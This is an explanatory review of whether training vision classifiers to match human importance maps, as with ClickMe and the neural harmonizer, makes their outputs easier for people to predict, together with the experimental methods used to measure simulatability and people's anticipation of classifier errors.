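# Whether human-aligned feature importance makes vision models predictable to people

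## The claim that a model which looks where people look is easier to predict

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for the object in it. Current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn the task from labeled examples. Researchers commonly compare them on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network computes a score for every category and outputs the one with the highest score. Its top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs it labels correctly.

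Accuracy does not measure which parts of a photograph a classifier relies on. One network may label a horse correctly because of the head and legs, another because of the grass and fencing that surround most horses in its training photographs. Some researchers therefore train classifiers to rely on the regions that people consider important for recognizing the object. They hope this will make the classifiers more accurate and better models of human vision. They also expect it to help people predict what the classifiers will do, including when they will fail.

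### Saliency maps and human importance maps

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an image overlay that scores how much each region influenced a model's output. In the classic method, the score is a gradient. If the classifier is a function $f$ and the photograph is a list of pixel values $x$, the gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ gives the rate at which the output changes when each pixel value changes slightly. Pixels with large gradients appear bright on the map. Grad-CAM, a coarser variant, takes the gradient at a late layer of the network, where a small grid of cells has replaced the pixels, and uses it to weight and add up the layer's feature channels. This produces a smooth patch over part of the photograph instead of a scatter of bright pixels.

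A human importance map shows which regions of an image people mark as important for recognizing the object in it. A standard source is ClickMe, an online game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning what and where to attend*. The player sees a photograph labeled with its category and paints over the most informative parts with the mouse, while a neural network classifies a version that shows only the painted parts. The round ends when the correct category is among the network's top five predictions or when seven seconds have passed, and 47% of rounds reached this time limit. Faster recognition earns more points, which discourages random painting. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps on 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

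The maps tend to highlight parts of objects. Players nearly always painted the faces of animals, even snakes. On vehicles, they favored the front and distinctive parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits.

Linsley and colleagues tested whether the regions people mark as important are the ones they need to recognize something. They flashed partly masked photographs to 120 participants, who had about half a second to decide whether each one contained an animal. One group saw the regions that ClickMe players had favored. The other saw regions from SALICON, a dataset that uses mouse tracking to approximate where people look when they view a scene without a task. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible, while the SALICON group needed the whole photograph. The ClickMe regions are therefore enough for a coarse judgment, such as whether a photograph contains an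 animal, but the experiment did not test finer ones, such as distinguishing two breeds of dog.

"Where people look" can mean two things. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), for example, scores vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) against SALICON's maps of free viewing. A model that matches people on those maps may not match them on ClickMe.

### The neural harmonizer

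Training on human importance maps began with the ClickMe paper. Linsley and colleagues added an attention module to a standard network and penalized differences between the module's activity and the ClickMe maps. The network's features then explained 89% of the explainable variation in the human maps, up from 64%, and its error rate fell. They call the resulting attention more interpretable, and they measure interpretability by similarity to human maps and overlap with object outlines. Neither measure involves a person trying to understand or predict the network.

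Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, made the approach general. Their neural harmonizer is a training method that adds a penalty for differences between a model's saliency maps and human importance maps, and it works on any network with a computable gradient. Training minimizes this loss:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| \, z\big(\mathcal{P}_i(g(f_\theta, x))\big)^+ - z\big(\mathcal{P}_i(\phi)\big)^+ \right\|_2 \; + \; \mathcal{L}_{CCE}(f_\theta, x, y) \; + \; \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

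The first term is the new one. Its parts are as follows:

- $g(f_\theta, x)$ is the model's saliency map for the photograph $x$, computed as the gradient, and $\phi$ is the human importance map for the same photograph.
- $\mathcal{P}_i$ produces level $i$ of a Gaussian pyramid, a stack of ever more blurred and shrunken copies of a map. Players paint roughly, so the comparison at several scales lets the model match the region without matching every pixel.
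- $z$ standardizes each map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Only the pattern then counts, whatever the overall size of the values.
- The superscript $+$ sets negative values to zero, which restricts the comparison to regions of above-average importance.

The second term, cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the correct label $y$. The third penalizes large network weights $\theta$, a common way to reduce overfitting. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the map and weight penalties, respectively. Photographs without a ClickMe map contribute no map penalty.

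This loss does not reward a network for making the mistakes people make. The label in the second term is always the correct one, and human data enter only through the map. Any similarity between a harmonized model's mistakes and people's would be a side effect.

Fel and colleagues score alignment by ranking the regions of each photograph by importance, once for the model and once for people, and correlating the two rankings. They then divide by the correlation between random halves of the human players, which is 0.66, so that 100% means a model matches people as well as people match each other. A vision transformer scored 28.7% after ordinary training and 72.6% after harmonization, equivalent to raw correlations of about 0.19 and about 0.48. Its top-1 accuracy also improved by 4%. The three other networks that the team harmonized also moved much closer to the human maps.

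The effect is large on this measure, which uses the same kind of gradient map that the penalty acts on, although the test photographs were new to the models. An appendix to the paper reports a second measure, attention rollout, which traces how a transformer weights the patches of the image from layer to layer. Harmonization barely changed the correlation between rollout maps and ClickMe maps, which was 0.393 for the ordinary transformer and 0.38 for the harmonized one. A person who viewed the rollout maps would have no reason to call one model more human-like than the other. Fel and colleagues infer that the harmonizer changes how the network turns visual information into a decision but not how it allocates attention.

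### Accuracy and alignment since 2022

The harmonizer was a response to Fel and colleagues' finding, across 84 networks, that alignment with ClickMe maps had risen with accuracy only up to a point. The best-aligned network, DenseNet121, reached 38% of the human ceiling. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached 22%, no better than a network with 63% accuracy. In a control comparison, the average of all ClickMe maps, which is little more than a blob near the middle of the frame, matched individual human maps at least as well as half of the networks did.

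Later work found a curve with the same shape as in 2022 but a different peak. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, tested hundreds of networks from a public library. Alignment peaked at about 50%, in a network whose training included images altered to fool it, and fell steeply among more accurate networks. Two of the three authors had also worked on the 2022 paper, so this is more an update than an independent replication. They suggest that the most accurate networks exploit features that people do not use for recognition, such as background textures and the overall statistics of an image.

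Harmonized networks improved in both accuracy and alignment, so higher accuracy does not have to reduce alignment. The training objective also affects alignment. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the architecture and data constant and varied only the balance between learning to label images and learning what images in general are like. Alignment with ClickMe maps was highest for a mixture of the two. Higher accuracy alone no longer brings classifiers closer to human importance maps, so anyone who wants alignment has to train for it. Whether that training is worthwhile for users depends on benefits such as predictability.

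### Two versions of the claim

Fel and colleagues make the claim in their introduction, as one of the reasons for wanting models with human visual strategies. They write that more human-like models of object recognition "would also resolve the problems with predictability and ..." (deep neural networks). The paper does not test this, since no participant tries to predict a network's answer. Its experiments compare feature importance maps from people and networks, and in one further experiment people and networks classify partly masked photographs.

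Later work from an overlapping group came closer to testing this claim. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked 377 people to point to where an internal feature of a vision transformer would respond in a new photograph, or to describe the feature in words. Across six models, features were easier to interpret where the model's representation followed broad human categories, but fine-grained agreement with human perception showed no such relation. This suggests that the kind of alignment matters, though six models is a small sample and participants judged internal features, not the model's final label.

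In the original claim, "predictability" covers two situations. In the first, a person sees only the photograph, and the claim is that an aligned model's answer is easier to anticipate. In the second, the person also sees the model's saliency map, and the claim is that an aligned model's maps are more useful for prediction. One claim could hold for a model even if the other does not.

Predicting a model's answers without seeing its importance map requires that people expect the model to answer as they would, and that similar maps lead to similar behavior. Someone who recognizes the object in a photograph and expects the model to name it will predict all of the model's correct answers, whether or not the model is aligned. Alignment can therefore help mainly on photographs the model gets wrong, and only if a person would give the same wrong answer.

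Similar importance maps may not be enough to make a model easier to predict. Fel and colleagues themselves caution that two observers can rely on the same regions and still use them differently to reach a decision. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) review whether systems with similar internal representations behave alike, and conclude that closer representations do not always bring more aligned behavior. Their main example concerns how well models learn from few examples, so it is a reason for caution about inferring similar behavior from similar maps, but not direct evidence about errors. A model can also answer correctly while relying on different regions than people do. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents a saliency method for vision-language models, describes a correct answer about a sports scene that was based on the surface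 and lines of the court, while people attended to the players.

The version with maps grew out of a disappointing finding that Fel (2024) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*. Saliency methods were enough to reveal a model's biases in simple settings but were of little use to real users in complex ones. Fel considers two possible explanations. One is that the models' reasoning is too unlike a person's for any map of it to make sense, a problem his neural harmonizer is meant to fix. The other is that the maps show where the relevant evidence is but not what the model takes from it.

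An aligned model's maps can improve prediction only if people read them correctly. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that people who see an account of a model's decision process read intent into it, much as they would with a human explainer, and that the account helps them only if that intent matches what the model does. For example, people may take a map centered on a dog's face to mean that the model recognized the dog as a person would, which may be false even when the map is accurate. The map may also be inaccurate, since resemblance to human attention does not guarantee that a map reflects what drives the output, as *GLIMPSE* points out.

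Fel's second explanation has some experimental support. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), which the harmonizer paper cites on predictability, found that saliency maps helped people in two of three scenarios, detecting a bias and learning an unfamiliar classification strategy. None of the tested methods helped in the third, understanding a model's failures. The maps added nothing useful where the decisive regions of the different classes looked alike, however faithful the maps were. People in that position already know where the evidence is and need to know how the model uses it. The harmonizer's penalty acts only on the location of the evidence, so better-aligned maps would not supply that information.

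## How experiments measure whether people can predict a model

Researchers can test directly whether people can predict a model by having them try. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed such tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They thought researchers at the time mostly judged interpretability by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers now call a model simulatable if people can predict its outputs on new inputs.

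People's ratings of an explanation are easier to collect than their predictions, but they appear to be a poor guide to how well the explanation helps people predict a model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had students rate explanations of text and tabular classifiers on a seven-point scale and also predict the classifiers' outputs. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in the students' accuracy somewhere between a loss of 2.9 percentage points and a gain of 5.2. Ratings may be weakly related to accuracy, but the relationship is too uncertain for them to replace a prediction test.

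### The prediction tasks

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the person must match the model "regardless of the true output", so correctly predicting a model's mistake counts as a success. Success on new inputs shows that the person has found a rule that agrees with the model's behavior, though it may differ from the rule the model uses. For example, if every white background in the test is snow, someone who thinks a classifier recognizes wolves by snow will do as well as someone who thinks it reacts to any white background.

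*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) points out that when the person also has an explanation, forward simulation can provide evidence about both its intelligibility and its faithfulness. The explanation has to make sense to the person and reflect what drives the model's output, and a failed test does not show which of these was missing.

A narrower task is to predict only whether the model will be right. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, when they asked 64 people whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a photograph. When the photograph contained the animal, predicting a detection meant predicting that the network would be right. Some photographs did not contain the animal, so a detection would be a mistake. People can often make this kind of judgment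 without knowing how the model works, because a blurred or half-hidden animal looks hard to detect. Success therefore shows that people have a sense of the model's limits, which may be all a supervisor needs, but not that they understand how it reaches its answers.

Counterfactual simulation tests whether people understand how changing an input affects a model's output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal replaced this with a task that is easier to score, in which people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited copy of the input. Recent work on language models, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), also uses Hase and Bansal's version.

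Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, used a similar task with photographs. Participants saw two copies of a photograph with different regions covered and chose the copy that would get the higher score for the original label. This tests whether people know what the output depends on, for example whether the classifier would still label a photograph "horse" if the fence in it were covered. The task's weakness is that edited inputs can be unnatural. One of Hase and Bansal's edited film reviews reads "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Shitole and colleagues suspect that blacked-out patches in photographs create false edges that lower the classifier's score. If so, a participant could reason correctly about the animal and still give the wrong answer.

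In the remaining task, used by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, people point to where one of the model's internal features will respond in a new photograph. Someone who points correctly knows what the feature detects, but may still be unable to predict the model's label, which depends on how the network combines this feature with many others.

### Fidelity, sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a person completes $n$ trials of forward simulation. On trial $i$, the photograph is $x_i$, its true label is $y_i$, the model's output is $f(x_i)$ and the person's prediction is $h(x_i)$. Fidelity is the share of trials on which the prediction matches the output:

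$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The true label does not appear in the formula, so if a model labels a barn "flagpole", the prediction "flagpole" counts as a match and "barn" does not.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, split fidelity into two rates. Sensitivity is fidelity on the trials where the model is right, and specificity is fidelity on the trials where it is wrong:

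$$\text{sensitivity} = P\big(h(x) = f(x) \mid f(x) = y\big), \qquad \text{specificity} = P\big(h(x) = f(x) \mid f(x) \neq y\big)$$

If the model is right on a share $a$ of the trials, the three quantities are related as follows:

$$\text{fidelity} = a \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-a) \cdot \text{specificity}$$

A person's fidelity thus depends partly on how often the model happens to be right in the test.

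### Utility-K

Fidelity describes how well people predict a model. To measure how much an explanation helps them, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* compares two groups. Both groups study the same $K$ photographs together with the model's outputs, but only one of them sees explanations. Both then predict the model's outputs for new photographs. With $\psi^{(K)}$ for a person trained with explanations and $\psi^{(0)}$ for a person trained without them, the score is:

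$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

The zero refers to people who trained without explanations. For example, if they correctly predict 60% of the model's outputs and people who trained with explanations predict 75%, Utility-K is 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a value below 1 means they made people's predictions less accurate.

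The paper's experiments had three training sessions of five photographs each, with a test on seven new photographs after each session. The paper summarizes the sessions with a single score, Utility, which it defines as the area under the Utility-K curve. The published Utility scores match the average of the three sessions' Utility-K values, so values of 1.25, 1.20 and 1.15 would give a Utility of 1.20.

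A ratio is convenient for comparing several explanation methods on one task, but it is less suitable for comparing tasks. If people already predict 80% of the outputs without explanations, even perfect prediction gives a ratio of only 1.25. The ratio also does not distinguish sensitivity from specificity. Suppose the model is right on half of the trials, and people trained without explanations have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%, so their fidelity is 60%. Explanations could produce a Utility-K of 1.25 by raising specificity to 80%, or by raising sensitivity to 100% without making the model's errors any easier to predict.

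### The base-rate problem

Raw fidelity is misleading because most classifiers that people use are right most of the time. If a model is right on 90% of photographs, a person who names the true label every time has a fidelity of 90% without foreseeing a single error. Someone who foresees half of the errors, but also wrongly expects an error on one in ten of the other photographs, scores only 86%, despite knowing more about the model's failures.

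Researchers address this by choosing trials in which the model often errs. Hase and Bansal, whose classifiers had two possible outputs, included equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases for each output. Yang and colleagues used 50 photographs that the model classified correctly and 100 that it misclassified. The table gives the expected fidelity of three imaginary participants who choose between two labels.

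| Participant | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity if the model is right on 90% of trials | Fidelity if it is right on 50% | Fidelity if it is right on 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the true label | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 33% |
| Foresees half of the errors, with some false alarms | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% | 63% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When trials are balanced between the model's correct and incorrect predictions, participants who name the true label do no better than guessing. This balance matters less when participants do not know the true label. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* balanced its photographs of huskies and wolves but did not try to balance its leaves from two plant families, which participants could not be expected to tell apart.

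The base rate also affects comparisons between models. Harmonization raised the vision transformer's accuracy as well as its alignment with human importance maps. People who always name the true label will match the more accurate model more often, even if its errors are no easier to predict. A difference in raw fidelity between an aligned and an unaligned model is therefore weak evidence that alignment makes models more predictable, unless the two models are equally accurate on the test photographs or the researchers report specificity separately.

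### What balancing costs

A balanced test makes the model look much less reliable than it is, because about half of the outputs shown are wrong. Hase and Bansal checked that their participants understood this balance. Users of a classifier that is right nine times out of ten have less reason to look for errors and may notice fewer of them.

Balancing also changes which photographs people see. To find enough errors on ImageNet, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* used two categories that the network often confused, kit fox and red fox. Its finding that no saliency method helped with failures therefore comes from photographs of two animals that look much alike. Alqaraawi and colleagues selected photographs by the network's score. In pilot studies, people could hardly predict the output when the score was near the detection threshold and found it easy when the score was high, so the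 main study used the middle range. A different range would probably have produced a different level of fidelity.

An explanation can raise fidelity in a test with many classifier errors and lower it in ordinary use. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, people without explanations predicted about 85% of the classifier's correct answers (sensitivity) and about 33% of its errors (specificity). For people who saw saliency maps and selected example photographs, the rates were 79% and 44%. Since two-thirds of the trials were errors, overall fidelity rose from 50% to 55%. If the same rates held for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the explanations would reduce fidelity from about 80% to about 75%. They would raise fidelity only if the classifier's accuracy were below about 64%. The explanations could still be worthwhile for the more accurate classifier if missing an error is much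 worse than a false alarm, but overall fidelity alone can't show whether they are.

### Whether people see the explanation during the test

In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim originally described it, people predict a model's output from an input and its explanation. Hase and Bansal object that many explanations contain the answer. LIME, for example, explains an output by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behavior near the input, and the explanation includes a predicted probability. People can use that probability to give the right answer without learning anything about the classifier.

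A saliency map can leak the model's answer too. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* describes an extreme case, a map that encodes only the model's output. People could use it to predict the model perfectly without understanding it. Ordinary maps can leak the answer to a lesser degree. Yang and colleagues showed participants a map of the test photograph, computed for the label the model chose. In their example, the photograph shows a barn, the choices are "barn" and "flagpole", and the map gives more weight to the weathervane than to the building. This helps a participant choose "flagpole" for this photograph, but it may not help with the next one.

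Whether such a leak is a flaw depends on the experiment's purpose. Showing the map during the test measures how well people infer an output from it, while hiding it measures whether they learned something from earlier maps that carries over to new photographs. Such learning is more useful in practice, because computing a map requires running the model, and a user who can see the map could usually see the output too. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* therefore hides the explanations during the test, and Alqaraawi and colleagues showed maps only for example photographs. In counterfactual simulation, people can keep the explanation in view with less risk of a leak, because it was computed for the original input rather than the edited one.

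If participants can't see explanations during the test, it partly measures their memory. Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16 examples but could not look back at them while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Other designs avoid this by letting participants see examples while they predict. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, participants could consult earlier examples, and Alqaraawi and colleagues displayed 12 examples above each new photograph.

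Experiments also differ in whether participants see the true labels while they study the model. Hase and Bansal showed the labels, which makes the model's errors easy to spot and lets people look for patterns in those errors. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* leaves the labels out on the grounds that they serve no purpose in predicting the model and can bias participants. This choice may matter little for everyday objects, which most people can label themselves, but it could matter a lot for unfamiliar leaves, because lay participants can't tell which of the model's outputs are errors without the labels.

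### Comparison groups and control maps

Hase and Bansal tested the same people twice. Participants first studied examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same inputs again. This design controls for differences in skill between people, and the researchers attribute any improvement to the explanations alone.

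*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* disputes this, because the explanations always came second and people may improve through practice. The objection is sound in principle, but practice seems to have had little effect here. In the forward test, average accuracy changed by less than three percentage points for four of the five explanation methods, and for three of them it fell. Practice could have raised accuracy more than this only if the explanations had lowered it at the same time.

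Separate groups avoid the problem but require more people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* used 1,150 participants, about 30 per condition in each scenario. Hase and Bansal had 32, and their estimates for individual methods had margins of error of roughly 8 to 13 percentage points. Shitole and colleagues combined the two designs. Every participant answered each question before and after seeing an explanation, and separate groups saw different types of explanation. Practice should affect all the groups about equally, so it cannot easily explain a difference between them.

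Even with separate groups, a map might help just by making people look at the photographs more carefully. Experiments can test for this with control maps that contain no information about the classifier. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, one group saw control maps that highlighted visually conspicuous regions. These maps did not noticeably improve prediction, so more careful looking alone is unlikely to explain the benefits of the real maps.

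Yang and colleagues had no such control for their maps, so it remains possible that an overlay of any kind makes people more suspicious of photographs that already look difficult. Seeing any overlay may also make people doubt the model in general, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity, but indiscriminate doubt does not fit the figures. If people had reversed more of their answers at random, an 11-percentage-point gain in specificity would have come with a drop of about 23 points in sensitivity, but the actual drop was 6.

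### Answer options and participants

Participants in these experiments usually choose between two labels rather than among all of ImageNet's categories. This keeps the task manageable and sets chance performance at 50%, but it also makes the model's errors easier to predict. On the error trials in the study by Yang and colleagues, the two options were the true label and the model's wrong answer, so a participant who recognized the object and suspected an error only had to pick the other label. With two options, predicting the output is nearly the same as predicting whether the model will be right. A test with more options would show whether people can also predict which mistake it will make.

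Experiments also differ in whether people may decline to answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studies explanations that language models write for their own answers, scores predictions only for edited questions whose answer follows from the explanation. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input. If people could skip inputs, an explanation that applies to very few of them could score high while leaving most of the model's behavior unpredictable.

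The choice of participants affects both the baseline and the possible benefit. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish experiments in which experts do their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, from cheaper ones in which lay people do a simplified task. All the image studies described here are of the second kind. Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 25 for answering in less than a second per trial. Hase and Bansal required a course in computer science or statistics because their explanations involved probabilities. Knowledge of the subject may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning. A botanist shown a leaf may expect the classifier to agree with her own label, whereas a lay participant has to rely on the training examples.

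Some researchers now have language models make the predictions instead of people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can make predictions without using the explanation it is supposed to rely on. Language models would also be a poor test of whether human-aligned models are easier to predict, because that depends on what people expect of a model. The savings would be modest, since *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* puts the cost of testing one explanation method with human participants at about $50 per scenario.

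## What people assume about a model before they see any explanation

Without an explanation, people who predict a classifier's answer have little to go on except the photograph and their own idea of what it shows. Many seem to rely on belief projection, predicting that the model will answer as they would. Yang and colleagues connect this habit to psychological research on social prediction, in which people estimate what others think, want or will do. In many such tasks, people start from their own preferences, judgments and beliefs, unlike when they predict how a mechanism will behave.

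People who project form a belief about the photograph ("this is a barn") and derive from it a belief about the classifier ("it will answer 'barn'"). Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, describes a closely related expectation, that AI systems classify images as people do, and concludes that human and AI classification differ in many ways.

### Projection in predictions of ResNet-50

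Yang and colleagues tested for projection with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Participants read that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. In each of 150 trials, they saw a photograph and guessed which of two labels the robot would give it. They were never told whether they had guessed correctly. The photographs came from categories that were very easy or very hard for the classifier, and from categories it tended to confuse with these. Some pairs of labels were therefore easy to tell apart, such as barn and flagpole, and others were harder, such as two breeds of terrier.

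The classifier was wrong on 100 of the 150 photographs. The table compares two groups of participants with three idealized predictors that Yang and colleagues use as reference points.

| Predictor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Understands the classifier perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Knows every true label and projects it | 100% | 0% | 33% |
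| 76 participants without explanations | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| 66 participants with examples and saliency maps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

The participants without explanations matched random guessing in fidelity, but their high sensitivity and low specificity most resemble those of the predictor who projects.

The participants' specificity of 32.5% may overstate how many of the classifier's errors they foresaw, because some correct predictions could have been accidental. A person who mistakes a silky terrier for a Yorkshire terrier, and expects the classifier to agree, will predict the error by accident if the classifier makes the same mistake. Yang and colleagues did not ask participants for their own labels, so they could not tell which correct predictions were accidental.

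They also found evidence of projection in the effect of familiarity. Seven other people had said, for each pair of categories, whether they thought they could match photographs to the right labels. On familiar pairs, participants predicted the classifier better when it was right but worse when it was wrong. We would expect this pattern if participants were giving their own answers.

Participants could also have produced this pattern by assuming that the classifier was usually right, without assuming that it saw things as they did. They had read only that the robot "sometimes" made mistakes, and anyone who expects occasional mistakes should predict the true label whenever they know it. This would also explain the familiarity effect, because people know the true label only if they recognize the object. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by telling some participants the real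 error rate. Participants who had only assumed that the classifier was usually right should then predict more errors, while those who assumed it saw things as they did should keep giving their own answers.

### What examples and saliency maps changed

The explanations in this experiment came from Bayesian Teaching, which selects examples by simulating the person who will see them. For each photograph, the method evaluates many sets of four example photographs, two for each label. It gives each set to a simulated learner, which is a version of the classifier that sees only those four examples, and computes the probability that this learner will assign the photograph the same label as the real classifier. A set counts as helpful if the probability is above 80%. For comparison, some participants saw random sets, whose probabilities ranged from very low to very high.

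The saliency maps came from covering parts of the photograph and observing the effect on the classifier. The researchers applied 1,000 random masks $m_i$ to a photograph $x$ and recorded $g(y \mid x, m_i)$, the probability that the classifier then gave to the label $y$. The map is the weighted average of the masks:

$$M = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{1000} m_i \, g(y \mid x, m_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{1000} g(y \mid x, m_i)}$$

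A region scores high on this map if the classifier tended to favor the label when the region was visible. Some participants saw the map as colors over the photograph, and others saw the unimportant regions blurred. The two versions worked about equally well.

The experiment's 15 conditions varied the examples, the maps and whether the labels were real names or "Category A" and "Category B". Maps made participants better at predicting the classifier's errors but worse at predicting its correct answers. They also weakened the effect of familiarity, so participants were more willing to expect a mistake about an object they knew well. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that maps help people distinguish what they believe from what the classifier will answer.

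Showing people examples made no reliable difference to their predictions overall, compared with showing none. Compared with random examples, helpful ones improved predictions when the classifier was right but not when it was wrong. Examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories, probably because they taught people what the categories look like. Someone who has just learned to tell two terriers apart can more often work out the right label and expect the classifier to choose it, but this helps only if the classifier also gets it right.

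### Photographs that people find easy and classifiers do not

Many of the photographs in this experiment were also hard for people. A follow-up from the same research group, *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021), added natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that a classifier confidently mislabels but that people should find easy to label correctly. For example, ResNet-50 labeled an accordion "breastplate".

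The study had 160 participants and 89 trials. The trials were divided about equally among the model's correct answers, its errors on standard photographs and its errors on natural adversarial ones. Participants again chose between two labels, one of which was the true label on error trials. Folke and colleagues' coefficients imply that a typical participant without explanations predicted about 97% of the correct answers, 27% of the standard errors and 26% of the adversarial errors. With saliency maps, the figures were about 95%, 44% and 49%.

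People's default expectation therefore seems to be much the same for both kinds of error. The 97% sensitivity also suggests that participants recognized nearly all the objects in the standard photographs the classifier got right. If they recognized the objects in the other photographs nearly as well, their own recognition mistakes can explain only a small part of their success on error trials. But Folke and colleagues did not ask participants for their own labels either, and the wrong label on an error trial may have been unusually tempting.

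### Evidence that people can anticipate errors

Other experiments suggest that people are quite good at anticipating a classifier's mistakes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used images that other researchers had made to fool classifiers. Some were "fooling" images, patterns without an obvious subject that a classifier labels as a familiar object, such as a round golden blob labeled "bagel". Others were ordinary pictures with a small alteration, such as a daisy labeled "jaguar" after a change to one corner.

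Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. In seven of them, participants tried to "think like a machine" and guess the classifier's label. In Experiment 3b, they said which label they would pick themselves. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants matched the classifier more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers later used the same data to calculate how often participants matched it on average, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). The table shows both results.

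| Experiment | Images | Choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fooling patterns | Classifier's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2 | Fooling patterns | Classifier's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 3a | Fooling patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b | Fooling patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
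| 4 | Patterns like television static | Eight images for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Altered handwritten digits | Nine digits, without the original one | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 6 | Photographs with an altered corner | Classifier's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 7 | Altered 3D objects | Classifier's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions when there are many labels to choose from. In Experiment 3a, a participant who matched the classifier on two of the 48 images counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of participants who could not see the images would pass the test as Zhou and Firestone scored it. Agreement in Experiments 3a and 3b was clearly better than chance, but none of the 335 participants matched the classifier on even half of the images.

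Agreement also depended on which wrong labels participants were offered. Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the fooling images with four labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, participants chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared some visible feature with the image, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. The classifier labeled one image "volcano", choosing from 1,000 categories with more than 99% confidence. The image contained a bright orange curve, but the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could have such a curve. People could evidently tell what sort of thing the image resembled, but this was not enough to predict the label.

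The choice of images mattered just as much. For the same ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues compared the fooling images that people found most like the category with those they found least like it. People agreed with the classifier well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, although the classifier was equally confident about both. The researchers also generated new static-like images, on which people did no better than chance. Measurements of how well people anticipate errors on adversarial images therefore depend on which images and labels researchers choose.

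In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) moved to natural adversarial images, which are closer to what a classifier would encounter in use. For example, a classifier might label a bird "sundial" because of its shadow, or a straw beach umbrella "broom". In the first of five experiments, participants accurately predicted which photographs classifiers would get wrong. In the next three, participants also predicted what the wrong answer would be, which required more than noticing that an object looked unusual.

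In the first four experiments, participants chose between two alternatives. In the fifth, they saw photographs one at a time in a stream, as a person monitoring a classifier might, and could still anticipate errors. Nartker and colleagues suggest that ordinary people can sense how easy or hard a photograph is to classify.

### When people give their own label as well

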